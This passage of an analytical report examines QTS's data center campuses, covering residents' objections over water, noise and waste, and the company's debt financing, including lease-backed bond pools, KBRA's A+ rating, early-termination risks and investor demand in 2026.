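Local opposition could also stop campuses that QTS is only considering. In July 2026, residents of Clinton, Iowa, where QTS has proposed ten buildings, asked the planning commission for steep restrictions. The city decided to take more time over its zoning rules (Billingham, 2026, *Clinton residents request steep restrictions*). By October, opponents had put up yard signs near the site (Billingham, 2026, *Here's what Iowans can — and can't — do about hyperscale data centers*).

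### QTS's commitments and residents' objections

BREIT says QTS data centers built since 2018 consume no water for cooling once operating. They recirculate water in a closed loop, which takes a substantial amount to fill. QTS told The Citizen that each finished building in Fayetteville would use about as much water as four households.

Residents' complaints there have been about construction. Gioino (2026) reported in *America's data centers are thirsty. Rural towns are paying the price* that in 2025, people in the Annelise Park neighborhood complained of low water pressure and the county found that it had not billed QTS for more than 29 million gallons. A county letter from May 2025 said that one meter had been installed without the utility's knowledge and that use was significantly above the peak approved during planning. Residents were angry when the letter became public a year later,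 according to Skibell (2026) in *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water*.

In *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026), Fayette County called its own letter unclear and blamed a switch to new meters. It said QTS used less than 1% of the county's water production and had not affected household pressure. The 29 million gallons is about 0.5% of the county's annual production, which supports the first claim. The evidence on pressure is weaker because the county installed monitors only after the complaints. QTS paid $147,474 in back charges and denied any improper use.

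State officials found 40 unpermitted wells at QTS's Cedar Rapids site in 2025, and Linn County sought a $20,000 fine, according to Gioino. QTS says on its *Cedar Rapids, Iowa* web page that the wells are temporary sumps for draining the ground during sewer work and don't reach the city's aquifer. It also says closed-loop cooling saves more than 48 million gallons of water a year per data center, or about 340 million for seven. In its original announcement, QTS promised savings of 4 billion gallons for the campus, about twelve times as much. The lower figure may describe smaller data centers.

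QTS says it pays for all of its own energy and the grid upgrades it needs, so other customers don't have to. Democrats in Virginia's Senate disagreed in 2026, arguing that the state's tax exemption for data centers helped companies such as QTS while raising costs for ratepayers. Even if QTS pays its whole bill, its demand could raise prices by making electricity scarcer.

In October 2026, QTS announced a $14 million program to make homes in Fayette County more energy-efficient, according to The Citizen's *QTS Invests $14 Million in Energy Efficiency Program* (2026). The program could help more than 800 homeowners, at an average of up to $17,500 each, but it wouldn't change the rates everyone else pays.

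BREIT expects QTS to have created more than 40,000 American jobs by the end of 2026. BREIT's figure includes peak construction crews and jobs at suppliers and in local economies, so the finished data centers will employ far fewer people. In Fayetteville, about 8,000 workers are on site at peak times. Opponents argue that data centers create too few jobs to justify their tax incentives, according to CoStar's *Brookfield unit drops out of giant data center development project in Virginia*.

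BREIT also credits QTS with more than $500 million a year in tax revenue after incentives. BREIT assumes that all leased buildings are finished and fully taxed, so QTS's current payments are probably lower.

On 2 December 2026, Fayetteville officials acknowledged that noise from the campus was still a problem (White-Stevens, 2026, *QTS's Neighbors Make Noise Complaints to the City*). The city manager had measured 45 to 47 decibels on a nearby trail and described a constant, annoying hum. QTS turned off several generators, and some neighbors noticed an improvement. But one said that a finished building sounded like a vacuum cleaner running around the clock, which suggests that some of the noise could continue after construction ends.

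McGough (2026) reports in *Waste from data center projects is pressuring the Cedar Rapids landfill* that construction waste from the QTS and Google sites in Cedar Rapids is helping to fill the local landfill, which may have to send trash to neighboring regions.

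## What lenders' documents show about tenants, leases and debt

Lenders see details that QTS no longer publishes, such as how many tenants a building has, how long they must stay and who pays the running costs. Some of this becomes public when rating agencies grade QTS's debt.

### Two pools of buildings

QTS often borrows against a group of buildings at once, and two of these pools show how its tenants have changed. In November 2025, it refinanced ten older data centers with $3.46 billion of bonds backed by a mortgage on the buildings. The ten had more than 690 customers, according to CoStar News' *AI boom fuels record-shattering $3.46 billion Blackstone data center deal* (2025). Investment-grade tenants, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, paid just over half the rent.

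In July 2026, QTS borrowed $3.25 billion against a newer pool of 12 buildings in Virginia, Arizona, Texas and Ohio. Investment-grade hyperscalers lease the entire pool, and KBRA rated the loan A+.

| | Older pool, November 2025 | Newer pool, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 10 | 12 |
| Capacity | 214.9 MW | 493.5 MW |
| Share leased | 94% | 100% |
| Tenants | More than 690 customers | Hyperscalers only; number not given |
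| Rent from investment-grade tenants | 53.5% | 100% |
| First lease term | Not given | 15 to 20 years |
| Total debt on the pool | $3.46 billion | Up to about $7.6 billion |

Customers in the older pool lease about 0.3 MW each on average. Buildings in the newer pool average 41 MW, and one tenant occupies all three Richmond buildings.

These selected pools do not represent the whole company. They total about 708 MW, or 15% of the 4.8 GW that QTS reports under contract. The July loan covers only finished, fully leased buildings, so its 100% occupancy is partly a result of how QTS and its lenders chose the buildings. But full buildings seem to be normal for QTS. In *QTS Completes Inaugural Construction Rule 144A Notes Offering* (2026), its law firm, Simpson Thacher, puts occupancy at about 99% across more than 100 data centers.

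Some older buildings have lost value despite the AI boom. The pool's total value rose 18% between 2021 and 2025, to $5.62 billion, but the main Atlanta building lost 9.5% and the one in Suwanee, Georgia, lost 14.6%.

### How a lease pays for construction

A hyperscaler's promise to pay rent for 15 years or more lets a developer borrow before the building exists. Banks or private lenders fund the construction. Once the building is finished and the tenant is paying rent, the developer sells longer-term debt to other investors to repay the construction loan. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a guide to these deals by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that investors base the amount they lend on the rent in the lease. The tenant's credit rating, and any guarantee from its parent company, limit how high the debt's rating can go.

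QTS has used both construction loans and bonds at Fayetteville, Georgia, where Microsoft is the known tenant. In October 2024 it borrowed $3.522 billion to build two data centers there with 340 MW, according to Proximo's *QTS closes on hyperscale data centre construction facility* (2024). In April 2026 it sold $4.6 billion of bonds tied to another pair of buildings on the campus, DC1 and DC2. Treasury & Risk (2026) reported that the money went toward repaying credit facilities and other uses, including payouts. The bonds pay 5.7% interest until 2036, and Paul Hastings (2026), a law firm that worked on the sale, describes them as "non-recourse". If the project failed, bondholders could claim its assets but not QTS's other assets.

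Refinancing can also free money for the next campus. The newer pool's debt is about $15 million per megawatt, close to the $17 million that new capacity would cost to build today, based on Jon Gray's figures. Because QTS started these buildings when prices were lower, the loans may have returned much of what the owners originally invested.

QTS also has to satisfy utilities, which may build new lines and substations years before a campus uses them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone’s QTS Asks Banks for $2 Billion to Guarantee AI Power* (2026), QTS was negotiating in April 2026 with as many as a dozen banks for about $2 billion of guarantees on fees it owes to utilities. The banks would pay the utilities if QTS didn't. The $2 billion measures QTS's obligations to utilities and shouldn't be added to its construction spending.

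### Why KBRA rated the newer pool A+

KBRA first cites the tenants' credit and the length of their leases, which had an average of 15.2 years left. The leases also protect QTS from rising costs. Ten of the 12 are triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays all operating costs. Under the other two, the tenant pays for power, taxes and insurance. Tenants pay about 97% of the pool's operating costs, and power makes up about 75% of those costs. A jump in electricity prices would therefore hardly affect the cash available to lenders.

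KBRA then compares that cash with the payments due on the debt. The debt service coverage ratio is:

coverage = cash left after operating costs ÷ interest and principal due

Suppose a group of buildings collects $120 million a year in rent and the landlord pays $7 million in costs, leaving $113 million. If interest and principal come to $100 million, coverage is 1.13, which is KBRA's average for the pool during the first lease terms. The landlord has $13 million to spare, so its cash could fall by about 11% before it missed a payment.

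That margin is thin, but KBRA calculated it assuming higher costs and interest rates, immediate defaults by some tenants, and lower rents when certain buildings need new leases. Coverage should be higher if none of this happens.

The first leases are still too short for the rent to repay the debt. In the same example, if the owner borrowed $1.3 billion at 6% interest and paid $100 million a year, it would still owe about $790 million after 15 years and need another 11 years to clear the balance. Tenants in the newer pool can extend their leases by an average of 13.7 years, which would be long enough in this example. KBRA expects coverage of 1.92 during the extensions, but the tenants do not have to extend.

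QTS's actual loans are mostly interest-only, so they leave even more to repay at the end. The loans fall due on staggered dates, and QTS could have to refinance as much as $7.34 billion in total. KBRA uses repayment from rent to test whether new lenders would be willing to refinance the debt.

Clifford Chance says rating agencies give little or no credit for lease extensions at the tenant's option. KBRA gives them considerable weight in this pool because rents are below current market rates, so tenants would probably pay more elsewhere, and because some tenants have invested heavily nearby. The Richmond tenant has more than 400 MW of other data center capacity in the area.

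Ratings also depend on factors other than coverage and lease terms. KBRA rated $14 billion of notes for a Michigan campus BBB, lower than the QTS pool, even though coverage was almost the same at 1.14 and repayment did not depend on lease extensions. The Michigan campus still had to be built, while the QTS pool was finished and spread across several cities.

### Leases that tenants can end early

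Some leases in the newer pool allow "termination for convenience", so the tenant can leave even if QTS has done nothing wrong. The tenant would owe a fee, but KBRA says the fees do not fully cover the share of the loan that depends on those leases, and gives this as one reason an upgrade is unlikely. KBRA's public summary does not identify the leases or the size of the fees.

Google's lease at a data center in Sterling, Virginia, which QTS doesn't own, shows how far a termination fee can fall short of the loan on a building. *Early Terminations* (Gaon, 2025) reported that Google could leave at any time from March 2024, five years before its lease expired, for a fee of up to $166.9 million. The loan was $319 million. Even the maximum fee would have left lenders about $152 million to recover from a new tenant or a sale, although Google might also have had to pay the building's overhead for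 up to two years.

In *Data Center Leases* (2026), KBRA warned that wider rights to end a lease or give back space make income less predictable, particularly in single-tenant buildings. A pool spreads this risk, which may be why KBRA accepted a feature that Clifford Chance calls a "non-starter" for ratings.

If one tenant left today, QTS could probably charge a new tenant more, because current rents are below the market rate. This protection would be weakest in a downturn, when several hyperscalers might cut back at once and QTS would be looking for new tenants while market rents were falling.

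Tenants can often leave after repeated technical failures too. At one Texas data center, also not owned by QTS, the largest customer could leave after four serious power, cooling or humidity problems in a year. KBRA says QTS has never had a service failure that gave a tenant the right to leave, so this looks like a smaller risk for QTS.

### How investors responded in 2026

QTS told investors it needed to raise $40 billion in 2026, according to GlobalCapital's *Rapid QTS data center deal both a warning and a sign* (2026). That is more than its committed development pipeline of just over $30 billion, so the target probably includes refinancing.

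| Date | Debt | Amount | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Mortgage-backed bonds, older pool | $3.46 billion | Not given |
| November 2025 | Private placement | $1.65 billion | 7-year notes: 1.60 points over Treasuries |
| January 2026 | Asset-backed bonds | $750 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | Mortgage-backed bonds | $1.95 billion | Not given |
| March 2026 | Asset-backed bonds | $510 million | 5-year notes: 1.95 points over benchmark |
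| By April 2026 | Private placement | $800 million | Not given |
| April 2026 | Fayetteville bonds | $4.6 billion | 10-year notes: 1.375 points over Treasuries |
| Mid-2026 | Mortgage-backed bonds | $1.26 billion | 10-year notes: 1.40 points over benchmark |
| Mid-2026 | Asset-backed bonds | Up to $870 million | 5-year notes: 1.45 points over benchmark (guidance) |
| July 2026 | Term loan, newer pool | $3.25 billion | Not given |
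| August 2026 | Construction bonds, Georgia | $3.9 billion | 5-year notes: 7.228% yield |
| November 2026 | Private placement and bank loan | $300 million | 7-year notes: 2.45 points over benchmark |

These deals total about $23 billion, including about $18 billion from 2026. *长线买家已“吃不下”AI债* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, gives a much lower total of nearly $11 billion over 18 months. That figure matches the two large Georgia bonds plus the two earlier private placements, so it probably leaves out the other deals. The full amount is likely higher than $23 billion, because banks' construction loans often go unreported.

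In March, QTS dropped the ten-year notes from an asset-backed deal because too few buyers wanted them. GlobalCapital reported that investors were concerned that data center debt had not yet been through a full economic cycle and that QTS was returning to the market too often. Investors said that tenants such as Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were not enough to justify buying QTS's debt repeatedly.

The August bonds drew far more interest. QTS sold $3.9 billion of them, up from a planned $2.9 billion, to build part of a Georgia campus linked to Microsoft. Investors ordered about $23 billion, six times the amount on sale, compared with an average of 3.8 times for investment-grade bonds that year, according to 鲍's *科技基建融资代价高昂*, which cites Bloomberg.

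QTS still had to pay 7.228%. Investment-grade corporate bonds were yielding about 5.0% to 5.4% at the time, and bonds rated B, well below investment grade, about 7%, according to 东方财富网's *投资级评级却开出垃圾债收益？* (2026). The high yield helps explain the $23 billion in orders, but that figure overstates what investors would actually have lent, because they tend to ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only part of it.

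The August yield was about 1.5 percentage points above the interest rate on the April bonds, or roughly $60 million a year on $3.9 billion. Some of the gap reflects a general rise in interest rates, as GlobalCapital noted that the benchmark for five-year debt rose by 0.75 points between March and mid-2026. Much of the rest probably compensates buyers for construction risk, since the April bonds refinanced existing debt while the August buyers were funding unfinished buildings.

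In November, QTS tried to raise about $800 million through a private placement, a sale of debt directly to a small group of investors such as life insurers. It settled for about $300 million, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half* (2026). Of that, $100 million was a private placement and $200 million was a bank loan whose price was still to be agreed.

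Lenders may be becoming doubtful about AI debt. Some investors thought QTS was offering too little interest, even at 2.45 points above the benchmark. A year earlier, it had sold seven-year notes at 1.60 points over Treasuries, according to New Project Media's *QTS nets USD 1.7bn private placement with four banks*. Barclays found a similar change for other borrowers, with AI-related bonds going from paying about 0.10 points less than the investment-grade index to 0.44 points more within a year. That 0.54-point rise is nearly two-thirds of QTS's 0.85-point rise, though the two comparisons cover different kinds of debt.

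The other reading is that these lenders already held a lot of QTS debt and that Blackstone refused to pay a higher rate. Insurers limit how much they lend to any one company, and the private market is small. Borrowers issued just over $200 billion of investment-grade debt there in 2025, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮下的冷信号* (2026). Blackstone also borrows through many other companies, and people familiar with the deal told The Business Times that it feared a higher rate for QTS would make its other borrowing more expensive.

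The second reading better explains the size of the cut. Only three months earlier, investors had offered billions for riskier QTS construction debt when the yield was high enough. QTS could also wait, because it wanted the $800 million to replace a bank loan that can stay in place. But the first reading helps explain why borrowing costs had risen. If they keep rising, new campuses will earn less for their owners, even with the same tenants and rents.

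### AI use and unfinished buildings

Lenders in these deals, which reports often call AI debt, are relying on rent that is due whatever workloads the tenant runs. KBRA therefore had no need to analyze the workloads. Moody's Ratings' *QualityTech, LP Second Party Opinion* (2026), written for buyers of QTS's green debt, describes campuses designed for "cloud and artificial intelligence applications" without dividing capacity between the two. Gaon found that documents for data center bonds typically list tenants' names as "confidential", so outsiders can't use a tenant's other business to guess what a building does.

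If the August bonds are paying for the two Fayetteville buildings whose tenant Epoch AI could not identify, that tenant is probably Microsoft. But the reports on the sale do not name the campus, and the bonds could instead be paying for the site QTS is developing in Augusta, Georgia.

The best public count of QTS's unfinished projects comes from the investment research firm Bernstein, whose figures 东方财富网 reported. Bernstein puts QTS's planned American capacity at 14.3 GW, of which about 3 GW is operating, 4.2 GW is under construction and 7.1 GW has not been started. It could match only 1.6 GW of the capacity under construction to a known tenant. QTS says it builds against signed contracts, so some of the rest may be leased to undisclosed tenants.

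Bernstein's numbers probably include power for cooling. The operating and unfinished buildings total 7.2 GW, which at QTS's average efficiency would leave about 5.2 GW for computers, fairly close to the 4.8 GW under contract. By the same calculation, the 3 GW operating figure would fall to about 2.2 GW, still well above the 1.2 GW at the mostly newer sites that Epoch tracks.

KBRA's A+ rating is based on a pool of buildings that were all finished and earning rent, so it can't be applied to the buildings under construction. Late equipment or grid power could delay rent from those buildings, and the lenders' published summaries don't give enough detail to estimate how likely that is. The August bonds are due in 2031, and by then QTS will need to have finished the buildings and found new lenders to refinance them.
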